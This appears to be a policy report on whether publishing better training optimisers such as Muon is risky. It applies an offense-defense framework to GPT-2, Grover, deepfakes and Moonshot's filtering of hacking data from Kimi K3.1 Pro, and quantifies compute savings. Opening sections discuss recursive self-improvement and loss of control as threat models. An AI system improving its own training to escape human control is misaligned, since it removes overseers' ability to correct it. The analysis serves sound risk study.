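Kaplan and many others worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If AI could find better training methods quickly enough, progress might speed up even without more chips. Whether it would depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate this:

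r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is below 1, progress slows down, because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

Efficiency gains that depend on scale can make r look higher than it is. Suppose a method saves almost nothing in a small training run but makes a large run four times as efficient. A company that discovers the method and then greatly increases its compute will record the fourfold gain. During an intelligence explosion there would be no time to build many more chips, so such a method discovered then would give only the small gain.

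Davidson thinks the resulting error is modest, because companies probably compare new algorithms with those of a few months or a year earlier, and compute doesn't grow very much in that time. He gives the hypothetical example of a company that used 10²⁵ FLOP on its best model in 2025 and three times as much in 2026.

| How the company tests its 2026 algorithms | Compute used | Compute needed with 2025 algorithms | Gain |
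|---|---|---|---|
| On the 2026 model | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3 |
| On a model with the 2025 budget | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |

The second row is the better guide to progress with fixed chips. Using it lowers the growth in efficiency by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, which would reduce an estimated r of 1.5 to 1.1, and an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9. If r is close to 1, even a modest correction could therefore determine whether it is above or below 1. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their gains and asks them to publish the data needed to check.

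Optimisers may need no such correction if their savings are the same at every scale, as the comparison of SGD with AdamW suggested. AI systems that discovered a better optimiser could then use the whole gain at once on the chips they already had, and run more experiments to search for the next improvement. For people who fear recursive self-improvement, this makes optimisers more worrying than methods that only work well in ever larger runs.

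### Replies

Critics point out that if AI can speed up medical research, some people will die during a delay whom an earlier treatment would have saved. How heavily this should weigh against a delay depends on how likely one thinks a loss of control is, and how much the delay would reduce that likelihood. An extra year would help little if researchers don't know how to use it. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small while continuing to build stronger models, but Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

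Restraint may also let somebody less careful take the lead. This is a strong objection when a single researcher is deciding whether to publish an optimiser, since others may find the same method soon anyway. It is weaker against a rule for all American companies. Lifland and colleagues argue that such a rule would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Amodei, as Mowshowitz summarises him, answers that America has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Both arguments depend on America really being ahead, and neither helps much if the withheld methods leak.

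The reply most relevant to optimisers is that efficient training also speeds up safety research. Suppose a dangerous system is four years away, and researchers also need four years to learn how to control it. A new optimiser brings the system forward to three and a half years. If researchers spend a quarter of their time training models and the optimiser halves that time, they also save six months and still finish in time. If training takes only a tenth of their time, they save about two and a half months and finish too late. Much safety work involves studying finished models or thinking about theory, which a better optimiser does little to speed up.

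Some of that work, however, can't start until there is a model capable enough to study. A single new optimiser may not harm this work, because it brings both that model and its more dangerous successor forward by six months, leaving researchers as much time between the two as before. But researchers lose time if improvements keep arriving at a faster rate, which would happen if AI systems began to find them.

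## How optimisers differ from other machine-learning research that can be misused

Most arguments about publishing risky AI research have been about finished models, such as those that write fake news or imitate voices. An optimiser is harder to judge because it is only a means of making models. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare the two, which is to ask whether publishing a result gives more help to people who want to misuse it than to people who want to prevent the misuse.

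AI researchers often borrow arguments from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually warns the company that makes it and later tells the public. This tends to work because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have been worse still, because centrifuge designs don't help anyone protect themselves from a nuclear attack.

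### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider attackers. Some would get the knowledge even without publication, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. The more likely this is (counterfactual possession), the less harm publication does. Attackers also need the capacity to absorb and apply the research, which means coming across it, understanding it and having whatever else the attack requires. Sometimes they can use defensive research too, for instance by studying a detector to learn how to evade it.

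Publication also doesn't help defenders who already had the knowledge or can't use it. Whether better-informed defenders can protect anyone depends on how many people start looking for a defence, whether an effective one exists and how hard it is to spread. The owner of a website can change its code for every user at once, but nobody can replace all the world's locks at once.

The attackers who gain most are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". They draw it as a curve, but a simple formula captures the idea:

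chance that publication makes the difference = P(can use it) × (1 − P(gets it anyway))

Here the second probability is for attackers who could use the result if they had it. The table applies the formula to invented figures.

| Attacker | Can use it | Gets it anyway | Publication makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Criminal group with engineers | 60% | 10% | 54% |
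| Well-funded state | 95% | 80% | 19% |

Which attackers benefit also depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight matters most to attackers who were close to finding it themselves. Working code helps less skilled attackers, and a trained model's weights help those who couldn't afford to train it.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think this should not count, and that researchers should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, a hundred teams could each plausibly excuse publishing by saying that the other ninety-nine would anyway, even if they would all prefer that nobody published. This is a sensible test for a conference or a funder choosing a rule, but it is less useful for predicting what one team would achieve by withholding its work, because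 the others may publish regardless.

### Text generators

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and online abuse, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, after nine months. OpenAI used the time between releases to look for signs of misuse.

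OpenAI found little evidence that people were misusing GPT-2. Some people discussed misusing it on public forums with a history of spreading disinformation, but they showed little understanding of machine learning, and OpenAI saw no sign that they were writing code. This puts them below the framework's Goldilocks zone. Solaiman and colleagues were more concerned about people with moderate programming skills, who might build a spam tool, and about states and organised groups, whose activities they could not observe. We can therefore infer little about the most capable attackers from the lack of visible misuse.

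Before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built their own. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no experience with language models and used about $50,000 worth of computing. The students published the model, partly to show that OpenAI's delay was futile. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers.

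The replication is good evidence that a moderately skilled group could get such a model without OpenAI's weights, but weaker evidence that secrecy is always futile. The students had OpenAI's description of the method, another team's code and computing provided by Google, which a criminal group might have had to pay for. They also published their training text, and interest in it outlasted the dispute about the rest of the publication. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that this interest surged again once chatbots became popular.

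The other team's code came from Grover, a model built to write fake news so that its developers could study how to detect it. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used Grover to rewrite articles from propaganda websites. On a scale from 1 to 3, readers rated the originals 2.19 for trustworthiness on average and Grover's versions 2.42. But a version of Grover trained as a detector distinguished Grover's articles from human ones 92% of the time, while the best other detector was right 73% of the time. Zellers and colleagues concluded that keeping such generators private would leave defenders with little recourse, and they released theirs, at first only to researchers who asked for it.

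Publication did attract more defenders. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020), for example, builds on Grover to detect fake articles that include captioned pictures. But defenders may not need the generator. OpenAI's detector used a different, smaller model, RoBERTa, and recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. Researchers need samples of the generator's text to train such a detector. OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May, while it was still withholding the two largest, which gave defenders much of what they needed without giving attackers those two models.

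Detection also works less well in practice than these figures suggest. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95% of human-written articles and 95% of machine-written ones, and one article in a hundred is machine-written. Of every 10,000 articles, it flags 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so about five out of six flagged articles were written by humans. Attackers can adapt too. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76%.

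### Deepfakes

Research on image generation can contribute to misuse that the researchers did not foresee. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of people using it to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. They therefore advise researchers to consider the whole line of research and the models likely to come from it. Grover had already shown that a later model can be easier to misuse. It let users specify a headline, an author and a publication, soon after critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 had said that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation.

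Anyone who releases an image generator in stages has to keep the later stages from leaking. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned to let people use Stable Diffusion on the company's own computers before it published the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Once weights leak, an attacker no longer needs the money or skill to train a generator, so the Goldilocks zone expands to include amateurs.

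Many people have worked on defences against deepfakes. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon organised a competition to detect them, and Solaiman and colleagues cite research showing that people get better at spotting altered images with practice. But detection is little help against some deepfakes. A sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake. In one case, criminals telephoned a company and imitated its chief executive's voice. Software might have recognised the fake, but somebody would have had to install it on the company's telephones, let it listen to the calls and tolerate false alarms.

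Shevlane and Dafoe think this is typical of AI misuse. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and harder to change than a line of code. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

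Developers of finished models can also remove the dangerous ability before release. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that adapted Muon for large models, tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. The model's ability to break into software grew with that training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

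The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained on all the data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81%. The earlier K3 scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Much of the skill probably came from general training in programming, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it sells to programmers.

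DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. By that measure, the filtered Kimi gave attackers nothing better than they could already get, though the unfiltered version would have. The release therefore looks fairly safe when compared with what was already available, but less safe when judged as a rule for the whole field. Moonshot aims not to release open weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it places Kimi behind the best closed models. If every company followed that rule, open models would still become steadily better at hacking, some months after the closed ones.

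Defending against hacking is easier than defending against deepfakes, because software flaws can be fixed. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports Moonshot's argument that open models help more organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. That is plausible, but removing the security data presumably also makes the model worse at securing software, since finding flaws takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair or exploit them.

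### One optimiser, two uses

Zellers and colleagues trained Grover with Adafactor, an optimiser that two other researchers had published in 2018, because they found that Adam's memory requirements made training their largest model "all but impossible". For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, Adam stores about 4.2 million numbers for its running average of squared gradients. Adafactor stores only 5,120, one for each row and column, and estimates each entry from the product of its row and column numbers.

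Zellers and colleagues used Adafactor to train both the version of Grover that generated fake news and the version that detected it. The Brown students kept nearly all of Grover's settings, so Adafactor probably helped them too. Adafactor's inventors had solved a memory problem, and it would have been hard for them to foresee a link to fake news and mention it.

An optimiser helps attackers and defenders in the same way, by making their models cheaper to train. Grover gives a rough idea of what happens when both sides improve together. The table shows how often detectors with 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters correctly classified articles when the fakes came from generators of the same two sizes.

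| | Smaller generator | Larger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller detector | 91.0% | 79.5% |
| Larger detector | 98.7% | 91.6% |

Detection accuracy falls by 11.5 percentage points if only the attacker moves to a larger model, but hardly changes if the defender does too. A new optimiser that both sides adopt would presumably have a similar but smaller effect, since doubling efficiency helps less than moving to the larger model, which has four times as many parameters. This result is reassuring about fake news, where the contest is between two models, but it doesn't apply to pathogens, which better detection may not stop.

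Even in text generation, attackers and defenders may need different amounts of compute. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector had 356 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the GPT-2 model whose text it recognised. A defender who can use a smaller model needs cheaper training less than an attacker who wants the best possible generator. But a better generator may not deceive many more people. In a study by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, readers found hand-picked fake news from the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 credible about 66% of the time. The figure rose to around 75% for the next larger version, but was about the same for the largest, which had twice as many parameters.

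### Applying the framework to a new optimiser

Publishing a new optimiser is less dangerous than publishing a trained model, because an attacker without the optimiser can still use AdamW to gain the same ability with more compute. Withholding a trained model can deprive an attacker of an ability altogether, at least for a time.

Large defenders probably don't need the publication much either. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and are more likely than attackers to make a discovery independently. If so, publishing an optimiser gives these companies little they would not soon have had, but it helps attackers who would never have invented the optimiser themselves. Smaller defenders, such as university groups, do benefit. Counterfactual possession thus reduces both the harm and the good from publishing an optimiser.

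Anyone who already trains networks can easily apply an optimiser, often by taking it from a standard software library and changing a few lines of code. It is useless to anyone else, because it comes without data, processors or engineers. The Goldilocks zone for an optimiser therefore contains attackers who can train a dangerous model, or nearly can, but couldn't have devised a better training method themselves. That group is probably much smaller than the group who could misuse a downloaded model, which is the framework's best argument for publishing optimisers.

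The group may grow as training gets cheaper. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes how anyone could train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 on one rented machine with eight processors. OpenAI had thought this version safe enough to release immediately, and the cost fell because of better chips, software and data as well as better algorithms. But the example shows that a barrier that excludes most people can become trivial within five years.

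An optimiser paper also doesn't warn defenders about a particular attack. Grover showed social media companies what machine-written propaganda would look like, but a bank's security staff could read everything about Muon without learning which of the bank's procedures to change. Attackers don't learn an attack from the paper either, so this is no reason for secrecy. However, the usual security argument for openness, that publication prompts people to find and repair weaknesses, doesn't apply.

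Whether a defence exists, and how hard it is to spread, depends on the misuse. Defenders can repair software flaws fairly easily, have more trouble with imitated voices and may have no good defence against a new toxin. Shevlane and Dafoe's last two factors therefore have no single value for an optimiser, so assessing them means estimating how people will use the optimiser.

An optimiser's inventor can't take out the dangerous part, because the update rule is the same whatever the model is for. Muon contains nothing comparable to the security data that Moonshot removed from Kimi. Baptista reports that China has proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that look for software vulnerabilities. Officials can recognise such tools by what they do, but they can't identify a dangerous optimiser that way. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can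 favour defenders by preparing defensive tools and releasing those first, but an optimiser's inventor has no obvious defensive tool to prepare.

The table compares the four cases.

| | Text generators | Deepfake generators | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can attackers manage without it? | Yes, with about $50,000 of computing (GPT-2) | Only if they can train or obtain another | Yes, a rival open model scored higher at hacking | Yes, by using AdamW and more compute |
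| What else do they need? | Little, once the weights are public | Little, once the weights are public | Enough processors to run a very large model | Data, processors and engineers |
| Does it alert defenders to a specific threat? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a defence? | Detection, with many false alarms | Detection, which doesn't prevent every harm | Repairing the flaws | Depends on the misuse |
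| Is the defence cheap to spread? | Fairly, on large platforms | Not for private calls | Usually, but not for old systems | Depends on the misuse |
| Can the developer limit the danger? | Yes, by withholding weights | Yes, unless the weights leak | Partly, by removing data | Not by changing the optimiser |

For a single optimiser, the considerations in favour of publication seem stronger. Attackers have a substitute, and few of them have the resources to use the new method. Its effect on security is probably small and could be in either direction. Judging publication as a rule for the whole field complicates this. Suppose researchers develop ten optimisers, each 20% more efficient than the one before. No single one matters much, but if the gains multiplied, the tenth would be about six times as efficient as the optimiser they started with (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). A researcher would then have to consider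 the effect of that sixfold gain, which could let far more attackers train a dangerous model. Every defender would get the same gain, so the answer again depends on what the two sides would do with it.

NeurIPS makes a similar distinction when it advises that papers on image generators mention deepfakes but exempts papers on optimisers. The framework supports treating the two differently, though more because of what else an attacker would need to misuse an optimiser than because optimisers are general. That generality prevents an inventor from alerting defenders or removing the dangerous part.

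### Accidents and benefits outside security

Shevlane and Dafoe analyse only deliberate misuse. They suggest that researchers could extend the analysis to accidents by considering careless users instead of attackers, and they point out that the remedy may then be to fix the technology itself. For example, the developers of a text generator that tends to produce obscenities could delay its release until they had solved the problem. This remedy is little help with optimisers, because if a careless company loses control of a model that it trained with Muon, it is hard to see what change to Muon would have prevented it.

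The framework would be hard to apply to loss of control because it compares two groups with opposite aims, and the company that makes a disastrous mistake might also be the one doing the most safety research. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out harms that involve no attacker, such as unemployment or military instability.

They also exclude all benefits of publication other than security, and say that their analysis should be only one input to a decision. This omission matters more for optimisers than for most of the research they discuss, because most people who benefit from more efficient training are neither attackers nor defenders. Grover has few uses besides writing and detecting fake news, so helping attackers slightly more than defenders would be a good reason to withhold it. The same small disadvantage would be a much weaker reason to withhold an optimiser.

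## How much computing a better optimiser saves

All four views about who benefits from a better optimiser depend on how large the benefit is. Muon is the best-studied recent example. In published comparisons, it reaches the same loss as AdamW with about 10% to 50% less compute or training text, and the saving tends to be smaller when researchers tune AdamW carefully. On common estimates of how fast training methods improve, even the larger saving equals only about four to eight months of progress.

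### Muon against AdamW

The higher figure comes mainly from Moonshot AI, where Liu and colleagues found that Muon needed 52% of AdamW's compute, about a 1.9-fold gain. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, reports 48 to 52% for models with 30 to 200 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compares AdamW with ten alternatives and reports much smaller gains.

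Two other papers cover training runs that process a lot of text at every step. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) reports tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on far larger models at the chip company NVIDIA. The table gives the conditions of each comparison, with text measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

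| Study | Parameters | Tokens | How the researchers set AdamW | Muon's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | 9 to 39 billion | Grid search; Muon reused the settings | Same loss with 52% of the compute |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* | 0.13 to 1.2 billion | Up to 193 billion | Separate search for each optimiser | Same loss with roughly 70 to 90% of the text |
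| Essential AI | 0.1 to 4 billion | 10 to 50 billion | Search on small models, carried over to large ones | About 2 billion fewer tokens to reach a loss of 3.2 |
| Khona and colleagues | 8 to 72 billion | 1 to 3 trillion | No separate search; they matched the size of the updates | Lower loss, especially with large batches |

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that better optimisers save less computing as models grow. The best were up to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, lower loss no longer came with better test scores. Over ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.2% and the one trained with Muon averaged 67.0%.

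Moonshot's results hint at the same thing, but more weakly. On its fitted curves, loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.052) with Muon and C^(−0.054) with AdamW. AdamW's slightly larger exponent means that Muon's gain shrinks by about 8% with each tenfold increase in compute. If that continued over another 10,000-fold increase in compute, a gain of 1.9 would fall to about 1.3. But the two exponents are so close that a small error in either could reverse the trend.

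This doesn't explain why two teams that both tuned AdamW got such different results at similar model sizes. Batch size, the amount of text behind each gradient estimate, may be part of the reason. Developers with many processors use large batches to keep all the processors busy. As batches get very large, each token improves the model less, but this drop is smaller with Muon than with AdamW. Moonshot's batches held 0.8 to 2.1 million tokens, which may have suited Muon.

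Essential AI tested batches of 128,000 to 16 million tokens. AdamW needed more text than Muon to reach the same loss, and its relative disadvantage stayed the same or grew as the batches did. Khona and colleagues went up to 100 million tokens. AdamW deteriorated at the largest sizes, while Muon and SOAP kept training well. (SOAP applies Adam's rule after rotating each gradient matrix so that its rows and columns are less correlated.)

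If so, Muon helps large developers more, for a reason unrelated to scaling exponents. A company with thousands of processors needs large batches to finish a run in reasonable time, but someone renting eight can use small ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* discusses a rival benchmark, run mostly on one to eight processors with batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer, in which two relatives of AdamW beat Muon. So a small group, malicious or not, might gain little by switching to Muon.

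The NVIDIA results are the closest to frontier scale, at up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, but they don't provide a single figure for how much computing Muon saves. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 63.5% on coding tests with Muon and 59.0% with AdamW, but 80.8% on mathematics tests with Muon and 84.0% with AdamW. The Muon run also used batches twice as large and built up to them gradually, so the optimiser wasn't the only difference.

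### Why reported savings are often too high

When savings are exaggerated, it is usually because a new optimiser was compared with a badly tuned old one. Several papers that introduced new optimisers trained their AdamW baseline with settings borrowed from GPT-3. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* changed one of those settings, the learning rate, and AdamW became about twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimiser could therefore appear to double efficiency without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW. The paper lists claimed speed-ups for ten optimisers, of which eight were twofold, one was threefold and the smallest, for SOAP, was 1.4-fold. SOAP's inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim was the closest to what the paper measured.

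Giving both optimisers the same settings isn't fair either. Lion, another of the ten alternatives, works best with weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. Comparisons made partway through training can also mislead, because rankings often change when the developer lowers the learning rate near the end. Moonshot trained its 16-billion-parameter model, Moonlight, with Muon and an otherwise identical model with AdamW, and compared them after 1.2 trillion tokens, before that final stage. The Muon model was much better at coding, but the result might have been different for the finished models.

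*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, suggests that some of the lost advantage can be recovered. The researchers replaced weight decay with a rule called Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30% more efficient than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, its final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the researchers chose the settings for both optimisers by hand.

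*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) disputes the explanation by showing that changing Muon's learning-rate schedule reproduces Hyperball's behaviour. If that is right, part of the improvement came from a better schedule for an existing optimiser, and a skilled developer could find that schedule without reading about a new optimiser.

Even a fair comparison may hold only for the batch size the researchers used. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) retuned five optimisers at every batch size and trained small language models on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but with 2 million it fell to third, behind an older, related optimiser called Shampoo. Their explanation is that strongly reshaping the gradient speeds up learning but can also amplify random error, which is less of a problem in large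 batches. They also tried more than 200 rules for adjusting Muon's settings to a new batch size, and none worked best everywhere.

An optimiser that needs fewer steps doesn't always save time, because each step can take longer. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), a Muon step took about 15% longer than an AdamW step on a model with 760 million parameters, and a SOAP step took 2.3 times as long. If AdamW needs 1.3 times as many steps as an optimiser whose steps take 15% longer, that optimiser is only 1.13 times as fast overall. If AdamW needs only 1.1 times as many, the other optimiser is slower.

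Good engineering removes most of this overhead. Liu and colleagues report that the optimiser takes 1 to 3% of running time in large runs. *Dion* (2025) cites a theoretical overhead of 0.5% for a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, but notes that existing software makes processors repeat some of each other's work. An inexperienced group relying on basic software would probably lose more of the saving than a large company.

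The gains also come from pretraining and may not carry over to later stages. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a public model, with both optimisers. The Muon version scored slightly lower on all four tests, with 85.8% against 89.8% on school mathematics. Their other experiments suggest that Muon works best for fine-tuning when the developer also used it for pretraining. So Muon may not help someone who adapts a downloaded model, depending on how the original developer trained it. And if a developer uses half its compute for pretraining and half for reinforcement learning, and Muon saves nothing on reinforcement learning, halving the compute for pretraining reduces the total by only a quarter.

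Savings from different improvements don't simply multiply. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was 7.9-fold instead of the predicted 21.7-fold, or about two-thirds of the expected improvement on a logarithmic scale. If a new optimiser lost the same share when combined with a developer's other methods, a measured twofold saving would shrink to about 1.6-fold.

### What a saving is worth in months

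One way to put these numbers in proportion is to ask how long ordinary progress would take to deliver the same saving. If training methods become g times as efficient each year, a one-off gain of f is worth

months = 12 × ln f / ln g

Nobody knows g with much confidence. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. These figures cover better data as well as better algorithms, and Ho's guess also includes training after pretraining.

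Researchers estimate the rate in two main ways. Some choose a level of ability and track the least compute a model needed to reach it each year. Others fit a statistical model to the compute, ability and release date of many models. Companies often keep their compute secret, and tests become too easy within a few years, so both methods rely on few data points. The error bars on the estimates that Ho collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

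*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study by Ho and colleagues behind the 22,000-fold estimate, assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. Ho now calls that assumption clearly false, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for it could make the estimated progress as much as nine times slower.

The table shows, for several rates, how much computing optimisers of different quality save. Patel and Han measured the slowest of these rates in experiments on small models.

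| Yearly improvement in training methods | Gain of 1.1 | Gain of 1.4 | Gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 2.5 months | 9.0 months | 18.4 months |
| 3 times | 1.0 month | 3.7 months | 7.6 months |
| 10 times | 0.5 months | 1.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 60 times | 0.3 months | 1.0 month | 2.0 months |

A better optimiser saves more time when everything else improves slowly, because a developer without it would have to wait longer for other improvements to make up the difference. It saves less time for a developer whose compute is also growing. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and methods improve threefold, an optimiser that doubles training efficiency brings a capability forward by 3.3 months. (The six months in earlier sections counted growth in compute alone.) A malicious group with a fixed amount of compute would gain 7.6 months from the same optimiser.

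The estimates of yearly progress already include gains from better optimisers. Muon may therefore be part of one year's threefold improvement rather than an addition to it. In that case, publishing Muon didn't speed up the trend, though keeping it secret might have slowed the trend for a while.

### How much of the progress comes from data

Patel and Han found that from 2019 to 2025, better data multiplied efficiency by about 1.51 a year, while better model recipes, of which the optimiser is only one part, multiplied it by 1.24. If most progress comes from better data, optimisers matter less to the overall trend than the term "algorithmic progress" suggests.

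Comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3 also suggests that much of the progress came from data. The models were released almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that changes in model design could explain a gain that large. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that data explained most of the progress. He also saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more, such as the adoption of Muon.

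Patel and Han caution that their runs were small and that careful text selection probably helps small models more, because small models can store less of their training text. Large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also note that some model research made very large runs possible, a benefit that savings in compute don't capture.

An optimiser that works on a small model can fail on a larger one. The standard version of SOAP recovered from early instability on a model with 621 million parameters, but on one with 8 billion, training broke down until Khona and colleagues changed how SOAP used recent gradients. Fixing such a problem can help a frontier developer far more than a 10% saving in computing would, while giving no benefit to someone training a small model.

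The gains from data and models also overlap. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. In terms of compute, however, the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold, while the combined gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over the six years. Better data may therefore reduce how much compute a better optimiser can save.

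A well-filtered collection of general text can save a malicious developer more compute than Muon does, at least on small models. Openly published datasets are therefore at least as important as optimisers to anyone worried about training that needs less compute. But a dataset's publisher, unlike an optimiser's inventor, can remove the dangerous material. Distillation from a stronger model can save still more compute. In an early example that Ho cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger language model's performance with about 3% of its training compute.

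### One paper and ten years of papers

These figures support the NeurIPS exemption for a typical optimiser paper. Most new optimisers have been little better than a well-tuned AdamW, and a 1.1-fold gain is worth about a month at most on the usual estimates. The inventor would struggle to say anything useful about misuse, because the saving depends on the user's batch size, software and tuning.

The access view is better supported when it concerns the total improvement in training methods. If training methods improve threefold a year for ten years, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 59,000. That could bring a model that only a large company can afford today within a small group's budget. But optimisers seem to account for a small part of past progress. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.67-fold gain from replacing SGD with AdamW, and replacing AdamW with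 Muon gives a further gain of 1.1 to 1.9 times. Together, the two changes give a factor of 1.8 to 3.2, and Muon appeared seven years after AdamW.

Future optimisers could together save more than that. Ten successive improvements of 20% would multiply to a factor of 6.2, as in the previous section's example. If they overlapped as much as the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the total would be about 3.4. That would matter to a group that already has a third of the computing it needs to train a dangerous model, but most groups probably have much less.

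### What would make optimisers matter more

An optimiser that improved the scaling exponent would be a bigger concern. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) argues that Muon does this. It analyses a simplified model that memorises associations, some much more common than others. Ordinary gradient descent learns the common associations first and the rare ones very slowly, whereas Muon learns them all at a similar pace. In theory this gives Muon a substantially larger exponent, and experiments on synthetic data and language models support this. But in the larger tests described above, the gains stayed level or shrank as model size increased, so the theory may leave out something important about real training.

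AI systems could also find optimisers much faster than people do, though an early attempt was disappointing. In 2023, researchers used an automated search to discover Lion, which they reported beat Adam on a wide range of tasks. But in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Lion roughly matched AdamW, and it fell further behind as models grew.

Today's AI agents are far more capable than that search program, but their skill at this kind of work is hard to measure. In July, METR (2026) noted that a few high-quality tests measure agents' ability to improve training algorithms, but that the problems often don't resemble frontier research. An agent might solve a textbook problem well and still have nothing to add to a method that experts have spent years refining. The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss could mean that AI has begun to help with the harder problems, but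 it could also have other causes.

Better algorithms found by AI may also need more compute before they pay off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two simple models, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. In both models, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability. Raising it again to 200 doubles capability in the first model, but has no effect in the second until T also grows. Past progress looks partly like the second model, perhaps because researchers were looking for methods that suited ever larger training runs. AI systems working with a fixed number of chips might look for different methods, such as better optimisers.

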